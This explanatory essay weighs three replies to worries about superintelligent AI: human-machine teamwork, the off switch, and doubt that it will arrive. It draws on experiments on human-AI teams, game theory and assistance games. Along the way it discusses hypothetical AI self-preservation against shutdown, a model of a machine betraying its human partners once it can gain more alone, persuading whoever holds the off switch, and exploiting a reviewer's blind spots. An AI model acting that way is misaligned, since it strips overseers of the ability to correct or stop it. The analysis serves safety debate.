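# Three objections to worrying about superintelligent AI: teamwork, the off switch and doubt that it will arrive

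## The three replies and the worry they answer

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work that matters, including planning and research. Nobody has built one. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that building one could go badly wrong and, in the worst case, leave humanity extinct or no longer in charge of its own affairs. Many of their colleagues are unconvinced. Three of the replies they give are that humans and machines will work as teams, that people can switch off a dangerous machine, and that superintelligence will never arrive.

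Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has been collecting and answering these replies since at least 2016. His version of the worry is a good test of them because it assumes less than most. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* points out, Russell doesn't assume a sudden leap in capability or exotic weapons, only that technology keeps advancing until machines are smarter than people.

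### The worry in four steps

1. Machines may come to plan better than people do.
2. They pursue the objectives that people give them, or that they acquire in training.
3. Those objectives may differ from what people want.
4. A capable system with the wrong objective may be hard to correct.

The claim about planning is a forecast. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of conference slides from January 2017, starts from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans because they will take in more information and look further into the future. This premise doesn't involve malice or consciousness. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by Swoboda, Uuk and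 colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A program that only plays Go does not qualify, however well it plays, because a superintelligence would also be better than people at persuasion and strategy. In Swoboda and colleagues' own reconstruction of the worry, a machine also improves itself, gets better at doing so, and quickly surpasses human ability. The four steps above don't require this rapid self-improvement. Slower progress leads to the same outcome, though it gives people more time to notice problems.

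The step about objectives describes how engineers build AI. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, calls this the "standard model", in which humans specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He notes in the slides that economics, statistics and control theory also assume that somebody outside the problem has supplied the objective. Language models fit this model less well. Their developers set objectives for training, but nobody writes down what the finished model should pursue in every situation, so what it does pursue is partly a by-product of training.

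Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what the people it affects want. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really desire. An older example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell's modern example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks and learns to do so by changing what its users like, which he says has had disastrous results for democracy. The evidence for those results is weaker than he suggests; Slate Star Codex cites studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not radicalise viewers. But the general point does not depend on that example, because it is easy to leave something out of an instruction, and a machine that optimises the instruction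 has no reason to add it.

People correct faulty software all the time by patching it or stopping it, so the worry also depends on the claim that a capable enough system would get in the way. Russell argues that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something that helps with almost any final goal, so even a robot sent only to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch. Having that incentive doesn't mean the robot would be able to act on it, and the argument is about ideal reasoners, so it doesn't establish how real machines behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) develops this criticism in detail, arguing that both the informal and the formal versions of the argument need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears for human survival.

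Each of the three replies rejects a different step in the argument. People who say that superintelligence will never arrive deny that machines will plan better than humans across the board. People who trust teamwork expect either that human and machine objectives will stay aligned or that the human partner will step in when they diverge. The off switch concerns only correction, so someone who relies on it can accept every earlier step.

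### Russell's three lists

Russell gives all three replies in the last paragraph of his June 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He tells those who trust in human-machine teams that a team is not feasible unless the machines share the humans' goals. He tells those who would switch the machine off that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. He reminds those who say superintelligent AI will never arrive that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine one day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction.

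The slides of January 2017 give a longer list of ten "reasons not to pay attention", each with a retort of a line or two. The three replies are among them, with even shorter versions of the 2016 answers ("Value misalignment precludes teamwork"). The list also includes the complaints that it is too soon to worry, that nobody can control research, and that talk of risk might be bad for funding. Slides leave little room for careful argument, and the answer about teamwork assumes misalignment without defending it, which someone who believes in teams would dispute.

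An article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2019, based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, gave Russell room to argue against two of the objections. He describes "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and compares it to planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. He also criticizes a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, whose panel wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. He complains that the panel offered no argument or evidence. The article does not mention teamwork. In the same chapter, as Slate Star Codex quotes it, Russell says that reasonable objections to the worry might exist but that he has yet to see one.

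### Who gives these replies

Turing (1951) described an off switch in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for the BBC in which he imagined people keeping thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He took little comfort from this, saying that even if people could manage it, they should as a species feel greatly humbled. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered the off switch as reassurance, asking whether humans would not notice a machine driving them to extinction and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues add in a footnote that by 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, although he feared malicious use by people.

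In September 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI labs have ways of shutting down their systems and that lawmakers may need to make a kill switch mandatory, as The Indian Express reported in *AI kill switch* (2026). Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, came closest that month to the classic reply. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* quotes him as writing that an emergency shutdown is "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. He also warned that stopping everything gets much more difficult once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects a superintelligence to persuade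 whoever holds the switch not to use it.

So neither Clark nor Abbass uses the off switch to dismiss the worry. NDTV reports that Donald Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, but his conclusion doesn't rest on any of the three arguments.

Defenders of the other two replies are harder to name, and Russell attributes the teamwork reply to nobody. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Four relied on human oversight, including the power to unplug a system or shut it down. Three held that no mix of people and machines has to be threatening, because humans and AI can co-evolve and need each other. These positions match the replies only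 loosely, since "no credible near-term path" is much weaker than "never" and co-evolution is vaguer than teamwork. The episodes also span eight years, so some of those ten may have been talking about the AI of 2018.

The same work suggests that the replies are worth testing. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for where they diverged. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned cause and effect, about 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. Optimists and pessimists on this podcast mostly want the same things but disagree about what will happen, and evidence can in principle change those expectations.

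### How two surveys file them

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted the objections he had met into six classes: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He put "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off" under technical issues, and "Too Far", the claim that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, under priorities. Separating "never" from "not for a long time" is useful because popular versions of the reply switch between the two, which need quite different support. Teams appear only in a list of flawed suggestions for making AI safe, which Yampolskiy borrows from Russell. That seems the right place for them, since a person who proposes teams accepts that there is a danger and has a plan for it. The survey is best read as a partisan record of the debate as it stood around 2020. Yampolskiy is among the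 most pessimistic writers on the subject, and he likens the harm that sceptics may do to the delays caused by climate-change denial.

Swoboda and colleagues set out three arguments from the popular press as numbered premises and test each one. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Another is that the danger lies in human frailty, so fixing ordinary recklessness and bad design would be enough. Gary McGraw, a security researcher, took a similar line in 2026 when he blamed a badly engineered test environment for an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, The Indian Express reported. The off switch belongs to the third, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It is that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence from destroying humanity, because they would first have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs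 on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down.

They find the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, including the off switch, unconvincing because the argument rests on too low an estimate of what such a system could do. They find the decision whether to build one more promising, provided that people recognise the danger beforehand and can agree to hold back. The argument assumes for the sake of discussion that superintelligence might emerge, so it does not address the objection that it never will. It does not cover teamwork either, so neither survey analyses that reply separately.

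### What a reply has to show

At the end of the 2019 article, Russell says he is arguing with "skeptics", by which he means people who hold that the risk from AI is negligible. A reply therefore counts as a dismissal only if it shows that the risk is too small to bother with. Showing that the risk is smaller than the pessimists think, further off, or manageable with enough work may well be valuable, but it doesn't dismiss the risk. For example, if engineers could make a shutdown mechanism reliable after ten years of research, that would be a reason to do the research.

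Many people on both sides, including Russell, put the risk somewhere between "negligible" and "catastrophic". In 2016 he thought that solving the problem well enough looked "feasible but not easy", and in 2019 he called the risks neither minimal nor insuperable. His chapter closes, in Slate Star Codex's account, with a joke that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people on the problem and no panic. The joke fits less well now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the two camps now disagree about that step, which would cost money.

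Russell asks too much of the sceptics when he faults them for not explaining why superintelligent systems will *necessarily* remain under human control. Nobody can give that kind of guarantee for a bridge or a vaccine. Good reasons to think that loss of control is very unlikely should be enough. And even if the sceptics' objections fail, that doesn't make catastrophe likely, because each step of the argument for worrying still needs its own support.

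Together, the three replies succeed to some extent where each falls short alone. If, for illustration, superintelligence has a one in ten chance of ever arriving, and an off switch would work nine times in ten if it did, the chance of a machine that nobody can stop is one in a hundred. That risk is not clearly negligible, since few people would board an aeroplane with a one in a hundred chance of crashing. The calculation also holds only if the off switch would work nine times in ten on a superintelligence, and a record of switching off today's systems does not establish that.

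The replies diverge because they rest on different premises. If superintelligence will never arrive, there is no need for an off switch. Defending the switch by saying that no machine will be clever enough to get around it amounts to denying that superintelligence will arrive. Teamwork is most plausible when each partner has something the other lacks, but it is hard to say what a human would bring to a team with a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

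## When a human adds anything to a capable machine

The teamwork objection assumes that a person working with a machine will keep outperforming the machine alone. If that is true, companies and armies have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because a rival that drops them will lose. A machine that stopped cooperating with people would also face teams stronger than itself. If the assumption is false, each human makes the team slower or less accurate, and keeping people involved means choosing to accept that.

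Researchers call it complementarity when a human and a machine together do better than either would alone. A machine can help a human without meeting this standard. A beginner who copies a chess program's moves will play far better than before, but the program would have won those games without the beginner.

### How good the human has to be

Consider a task with right and wrong answers, where the machine proposes an answer and the human decides whether to accept it. The machine alone is right with probability *a*. The human corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The team's accuracy then differs from the machine's by

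gain = (1 − a)d − af

The first term counts the errors the human fixes, and the second counts the right answers the human spoils. The gain is positive only if f is smaller than d(1 − a)/a.

Suppose the human fixes half of the machine's errors, so d = 0.5. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the human can overturn up to about 5.6 per cent of its right answers before the pair becomes less accurate than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.5 per cent, or one right answer in 200. To improve on the weaker machine, the human has to be more than 9 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. For the stronger machine, the human has to be more than 99 times as likely.

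The possible benefit also shrinks. Even a perfect judge can add only one percentage point to the accuracy of a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. And d probably falls as machines improve, because developers are likely to first remove the errors that people can easily spot.

A defender of teams can fairly object that the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error is a hundred times as bad as overturning a right answer, then a human who catches half the errors of the 99 per cent machine is worth having even if they also overturn about half of its right answers. That is a good reason to keep people involved where errors are rare and disastrous. But a person who cannot tell a bad answer from a good one adds nothing, however much is at stake.

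### Why two good opinions can make a worse one

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining the two opinions is safe in general, whether it averages them or trusts the more confident party. In their model, each party gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a fixed rule converts the probabilities into one answer. Each party is calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which it gives a 70 per cent chance, 70 per cent turn out to be a yes. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate party, whatever the cases are like, which is a weak requirement. Even so, every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party. Any rule that draws on both will, in some situations, do worse than either would alone.

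In a simple example, a doctor and a machine each assess the same 120 patients. Each gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of being ill, and 90 of those are ill. Each gives the other 20 a 40 per cent chance, and 8 of those are ill. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right about 102 patients. But they disagree about 20 patients, with each suspecting illness in ten of them, and all 20 are healthy. In each of these cases the assessment that suggests illness is the more confident one, so a clinic that trusts the more confident assessment, or averages the two probabilities, gets all 20 wrong and is right about only 92 patients.

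Each party knows how often it is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. If the clinic had kept records, it would have learned that disagreement meant the patient was healthy, and it would have been right about 112 patients. So the theorem allows complementarity, but only with extra information, and Peng and colleagues discuss where that could come from. Past cases can show when to trust each party. Independent errors also help, as in a jury whose members decide separately, but independence is hard to count on when the machine has learned from human writing and the human has just read the machine's answer.

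The theorem also leaves a narrow exception for a rule of following the machine unless the human is completely certain, because a calibrated human who is completely certain is always right. This suggests a modest job for people in catching obvious blunders. But real people are sometimes certain and wrong, and a better machine makes fewer obvious blunders.

The result describes the worst case rather than the typical case, and it covers only yes-or-no questions. It doesn't apply to two parties who build a proof or a design together. Experiments would have to show whether real teams lose accuracy.

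### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

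Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19, though that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when the humans were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, which is the relevant case for superintelligence.

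Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people did two tasks with the same kind of AI help, which was 73 per cent accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. In telling bird species apart, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90 per cent. By the formula above, the bird-watchers must have fixed at least 63 per cent of the machine's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but they did not test this.

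These results may not hold for every way of combining humans and AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned different sub-tasks to each partner in advance. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where teams might have the greatest advantage. The losses might also be limited to older AI, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

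But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found losses again when they repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies covered. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the team did worse than the better partner by 0.35. Teams did better when the partners divided the work, but this is a correlation across very different studies. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

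### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the most careful comparisons, because researchers can give doctors written cases and score the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues the most rigorous test it identified of open-ended diagnosis. By the review's account, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with ordinary reference tools, and half also had GPT-4. The result was disappointing. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) responded by building a version of GPT-4 that compares its own diagnosis with the doctor's and discusses the differences, and tested it with 70 physicians. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult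 cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
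| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The rows use different scoring systems, so scores can be compared only within a row. The AI alone has the highest score in all four rows. The gap in the Everett trial is small enough to be chance, and the AI's score is 90 per cent in the write-up's abstract but 87 per cent in its results. The 87.5 per cent in the last row follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

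Those counts are enough to fill in the formula. The AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions the AI got wrong, so d was about 34 per cent. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right, so f was about 10.4 per cent. To break even, they would have needed an f of about 4.8 per cent. They were right 4.9 percentage points less often than if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

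Most of that loss came from good advice that doctors turned down. In 61 of the 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the right one. Bentegeac and colleagues found the same pattern in nephrology. GPT-5's suggestion was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but doctors corrected their answers in only 85 of them. Bad advice did little harm there, since doctors changed only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion.

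If doctors simply trusted the machine more, they would risk giving up correct answers when it is wrong. In the dermatology data, when the AI was wrong and its sources did not seem to support its answer, doctors who had started out right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When the sources did seem to support the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the convincing sources at random. But they suggest that people will find it hard to correct a machine whose errors come with good-looking evidence, and better machines will presumably be better at producing such evidence.

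### Can better teamwork close the gap?

Everett and colleagues came closer to the AI's own score than the 2024 trial did, which suggests that design matters. Their transcripts also showed the kind of problem the theorem would lead one to expect. They told the AI to form its own view before considering the doctor's, but it apparently did not always do so, which would make the second opinion less independent than it looked.

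Another idea is to divide the cases between the AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard and whose team had tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. AI help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the AI's output too little weight. He proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This could well work better than either the AI or clinicians alone, but it would do so by removing humans from the cases the AI handles well, and the number of those cases grows as the AI improves.

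Some teams do better than either the human or the AI alone. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, an AI looking for a brain abnormality in scans of unborn babies scored 97 per cent and senior clinicians scored 96.8 per cent. A simple average of the AI's probability and the clinician's confidence scored 98.1 per cent. The AI's figure is a mean across several sets of scans, so the comparison is not exact, but the result is plausible because the two were almost equally good. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies that found full complementarity less often than expected, so it does occur.

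Written cases also make the machine look better than it would in practice, since somebody has already gathered the relevant facts and left out the noise. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models beat human clinicians in only 33 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. On a real ward the doctor may still be better than the machine, in which case the earlier results favour working together. However, none of the four trials in the table used a model released in 2026.

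### Forecasting, where the partners are about equal

People and machines now predict world events about equally well, so forecasting is a fairer test of teamwork. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An AI also won the platform's seasonal cup in September 2026, with humans in third and fourth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

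If humans and bots make different mistakes, combining them should help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested this with predictions of how new ventures would fare. Averaging the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other human-model pair in the sample. The only pair that helped was made up of two models, and the improvement was slight. Weak partners can also hurt a team. In Wilson's figures, a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse against the professionals than the ten best bots did.

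Both results come from combining finished forecasts. Neither contest tested whether a person might contribute more by arguing with a model while it works. The period in which people and models forecast about equally well may also be short. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were close.

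### What happened to centaur chess

Believers in teamwork often cite chess, which shows what happens to a human partner over decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov compares its intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. In 1998 he launched Advanced Chess, in which each player may consult a computer during the game. Players came to call such a human-computer team a centaur.

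The famous case is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament on the website Playchess, open to any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500, yet they beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Kasparov, in an account reproduced in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, credits their skill at "coaching" their machines to look deeply into positions. He also says that the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

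Freestyle chess is evidence for the teamwork reply, because it shows that a machine can overtake people without making them useless at once. Eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion, people still made machines better. *Modeling the Centaur* states that centaurs, which are teams of humans and machines, outperformed the best humans and the best machines in freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. It also states that the players felt they could tell where their own judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was superhuman overall.

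The remaining claims that humans add something are more modest and come mostly from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* concedes that no human could threaten an engine after about 2005, but maintains that humans and engines still research openings together. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the human also picks the lines worth analysing, but labels this a low-confidence guess. Most games between players with strong engines end in draws, so the results would reveal little of any human contribution. A proper test would match a human using an engine against the same engine running alone on the same hardware, and none of these claims is based on such a test.

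Chess engines still make mistakes. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, evaluated a position as essentially a certain win. Its opponent, the engine Leela, had already found a resource that changed the assessment. A partner could have helped Stockfish there, but it didn't have to be human, since another engine had found what Stockfish missed. Similarly, the best partner for a forecasting model was another model.

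People may still help choose a machine's task after they can no longer help carry it out. Chess doesn't show this because its rules fix what counts as winning. In medicine or politics, somebody has to say which outcomes are good, and people know things about their own wishes that a machine can only learn from them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a version of the reply that holds even if machines are better at every task. In 1817 David Ricardo explained why two countries both gain from trade even when one produces everything more efficiently. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up less of other things to do a task. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

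Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or write 200 letters in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or write ten letters. The machine is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a contract. If the person spends an hour writing letters, the machine saves three minutes, in which it can draft five more contracts. Total output rises, so employing the person is worthwhile.

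This argument correctly answers the claim that people will have nothing left to do, but it depends on machine time being scarce. If the machine had hours to spare, saving three minutes of its time would be worth nothing. The argument also assumes that the person's letters are as good as the machine's. If the machine has to spend more than three minutes checking and fixing an hour of human work, the person lowers output, for the same reason that the doctors in the dermatology trial lowered accuracy.

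The argument also doesn't show that wages would stay above any particular level. Nobody will pay more for the person's hour than for the three minutes of machine time it replaces. If an hour of machine time costs $1,000, the most the person can earn is $50. At $20 it is $1, and at $2 it is ten cents. Ricardo's countries could not quickly multiply their workers, but a company can add machine hours as long as it can buy chips and electricity, and that pushes down the price of machine time. Low pay would buy more if machines also made most goods cheap, but the gain would be smaller for housing, food and energy, because data centres compete for land and power too. People might still live well from shares, pensions or public payments, but that would depend on politics and ownership, which comparative advantage does not determine.

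Having a job also doesn't mean having control. The person writing letters has no say in which contracts the machine drafts or for whom. Workers have often won influence by threatening to stop work, but that threat is worth only as much as the work, and if this person stops for an hour, the machine's owner loses three minutes of the machine's time.

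## Whether working in a team keeps a machine's goals in line

The second premise of the teamwork reply is that a human partner keeps the machine's goals in line, or at least notices when they drift and steps in. If that is true, a person who adds nothing to the machine's output could still be worth having on the team for safety.

### Partners who want different things

Russell answers the teamwork objection on his slides with a single line, "Value misalignment precludes teamwork". Taken literally, this is false. A builder wants a high price and the customer wants a low one, but houses still get built. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to limits on nuclear missiles while pointing those missiles at each other. Such partners rely on some mix of contracts, monitoring and roughly equal power instead of shared values. The teamwork objection holds only if at least some of these still work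 when one partner is far more able than the other.

A contract can work even when one party is much more powerful than the other. A village shop can hold a multinational supplier to its word because a court stronger than both can punish whoever breaks the agreement. A contract with a superintelligence would work the same way only if the machine were weaker than the state enforcing it, and people who could count on that would already have much less to worry about. Contracts also leave some cases out, since nobody can list every case in advance. A decent employee handles an omitted case by asking what the employer meant, but a misaligned machine has no reason to do so, and the more able it is, the better it is at finding such cases.

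Monitoring could work even when the human partner cannot judge an AI's work, because another AI could check it. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and a licensing board can bar a bad surgeon from practising. However, the human partner would then contribute little to safety, which would depend on the AI doing the checking, and somebody would still have to make sure that this AI's goals are in line.

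Rough equality of power matters because it gives each side a reason to keep the other happy. Game theorists explain cooperation between selfish parties by the fact that they expect to meet again. Suppose a machine gets 10 units a year of whatever it pursues by working with people, and would get 4 units a year without them. By betraying them it could seize 30 units at once, but it would be on its own from the next year. If it values next year's units at a fraction δ of this year's, cooperation pays as long as

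10 ≥ 30(1 − δ) + 4δ

which means that δ must be at least about 0.77. A moderately patient machine keeps its side of the bargain. If it improves until it can get 9 units a year alone, δ must be at least 0.95. At 10 units a year no amount of patience is enough, because people no longer offer the machine anything it can't get without them.

So this kind of safety depends on people being useful, and the evidence on human-AI teams already weakens that premise. A machine in this position would also behave well only until betrayal served its goal better, so people could learn little about a stronger machine from years of smooth teamwork with weaker ones. The example assumes a machine that calculates how best to pursue a goal of its own, and it doesn't show that real systems do this. But anyone who relies on mutual benefit to keep a misaligned machine cooperative is also relying on it to make that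 calculation.

Russell's line is defensible if it is weakened to say that differing goals make teamwork fragile, rather than that they preclude it. People can work with a machine whose goals differ somewhat from theirs, and they probably do so every day with today's systems. But they can't assume that the arrangement will hold as the machine gets stronger.

### Assistance games

Economists call the usual version of this problem a principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) has to get an employee (the agent) with interests of his own to act for the employer's benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that a robot, unlike an employee, need not have interests of its own. People build the robot, so they can try to make it want only what its human partner wants.

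The formal version of such a team is an assistance game, which Russell developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. It works as follows.

1. A human and a robot share one payoff, which measures how well things go by the human's preferences.
2. The human knows those preferences. The robot doesn't, and starts with a probability for each possibility.
3. The human acts, speaks or gives an order, knowing that the robot is watching.
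4. The robot revises its probabilities in the light of what the human did.
5. The robot takes whichever step has the highest expected payoff, which may be to act, to ask or to wait.

Suppose a robot is 60 per cent sure that its owner wants tea and 40 per cent sure that she wants coffee. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1. The owner reaches for the coffee tin. The robot expects people who want coffee to do that 90 per cent of the time, and people who want tea to do it 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to get the tin out of the way. Bayes' rule raises the probability of coffee to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent. Making coffee without asking now has an expected value of 5 points, while asking first is worth 9, so the robot asks, which a robot with the fixed objective of making tea would never do. It would act without asking only if it were more than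 95 per cent sure which drink she wanted.

The owner also has a reason to help. If she knows the robot is trying to work out what she wants, she can hold up the tin and point. This separates an assistance game from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers preferences from people who behave as if it weren't there.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists what researchers have proved about these games. Under certain assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs, the human is on average no worse off with the robot than without it. A robot that is unsure what people want has no reason to resist being switched off. It will generally leave alone things whose value it doesn't know, and even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will act to give the human more options.

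These results help the idea of teamwork in one respect: the machine doesn't need to know what people want before the team starts work, so engineers have less to do than if they had to write down the right goal. But the results don't show that the teamwork reply is right, because the game assumes the shared payoff from the start. The mathematics describes how a robot would behave if it cared only about the human's preferences. It doesn't explain how engineers would get such a robot, and the reply was supposed to show that working with people would produce one. Without the shared payoff, a robot could use everything it learned about its owner to manipulate her.

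The robot's starting beliefs also matter. If it gives zero probability to the owner wanting no drink, nothing she does can change that estimate. Russell acknowledges other open problems. People make mistakes, so a machine that took them for perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. A machine that affects many people has to weigh their preferences against each other, including the preferences of those who enjoy harming others. And because preferences change with experience, a machine could gradually change people so that they want things that are easier to provide.

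Even a complete solution would leave the problem of getting everyone to use it. Russell expects commercial pressure to help, since one bad failure could damage a whole industry. His slides illustrate this with a mock headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner. That pressure works less well for failures that nobody notices. Russell is less hopeful about stopping someone who deliberately deploys an unsafe system, given how poorly the world has done against malicious software.

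### The human as reviewer

If nobody can guarantee that the machine shares human goals, the team's safety depends on the human reviewer spotting and blocking harmful actions. Suppose the reviewer catches each harmful action with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of catching all ten out of ten harmful actions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so at least one gets through about 65 per cent of the time. To bring that below 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of harmful actions.

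This calculation assumes that work carries on after each catch. If people stopped the machine for good the first time they caught it, something would get through only if the reviewer missed the first attempt, which has a 10 per cent chance. That favours the reviewer, but people would have to recognise the action as a sign of a bad machine and not just another bug. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the reviewer's misses are independent. If the reviewer has a blind spot, all ten actions may get through together, and a machine that knew about the blind spot could exploit it.

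Reviewers may also trust the machine too much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever overrule software that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks that if experienced judges defer to such simple software, people will struggle to push back when a superhuman AI vouches for an even more capable one. He gives no data on the judges, and the medical trials support him only partly. Doctors' more common mistake was to reject good advice, though in dermatology they usually gave up a correct answer when the AI supported a wrong one with convincing sources.

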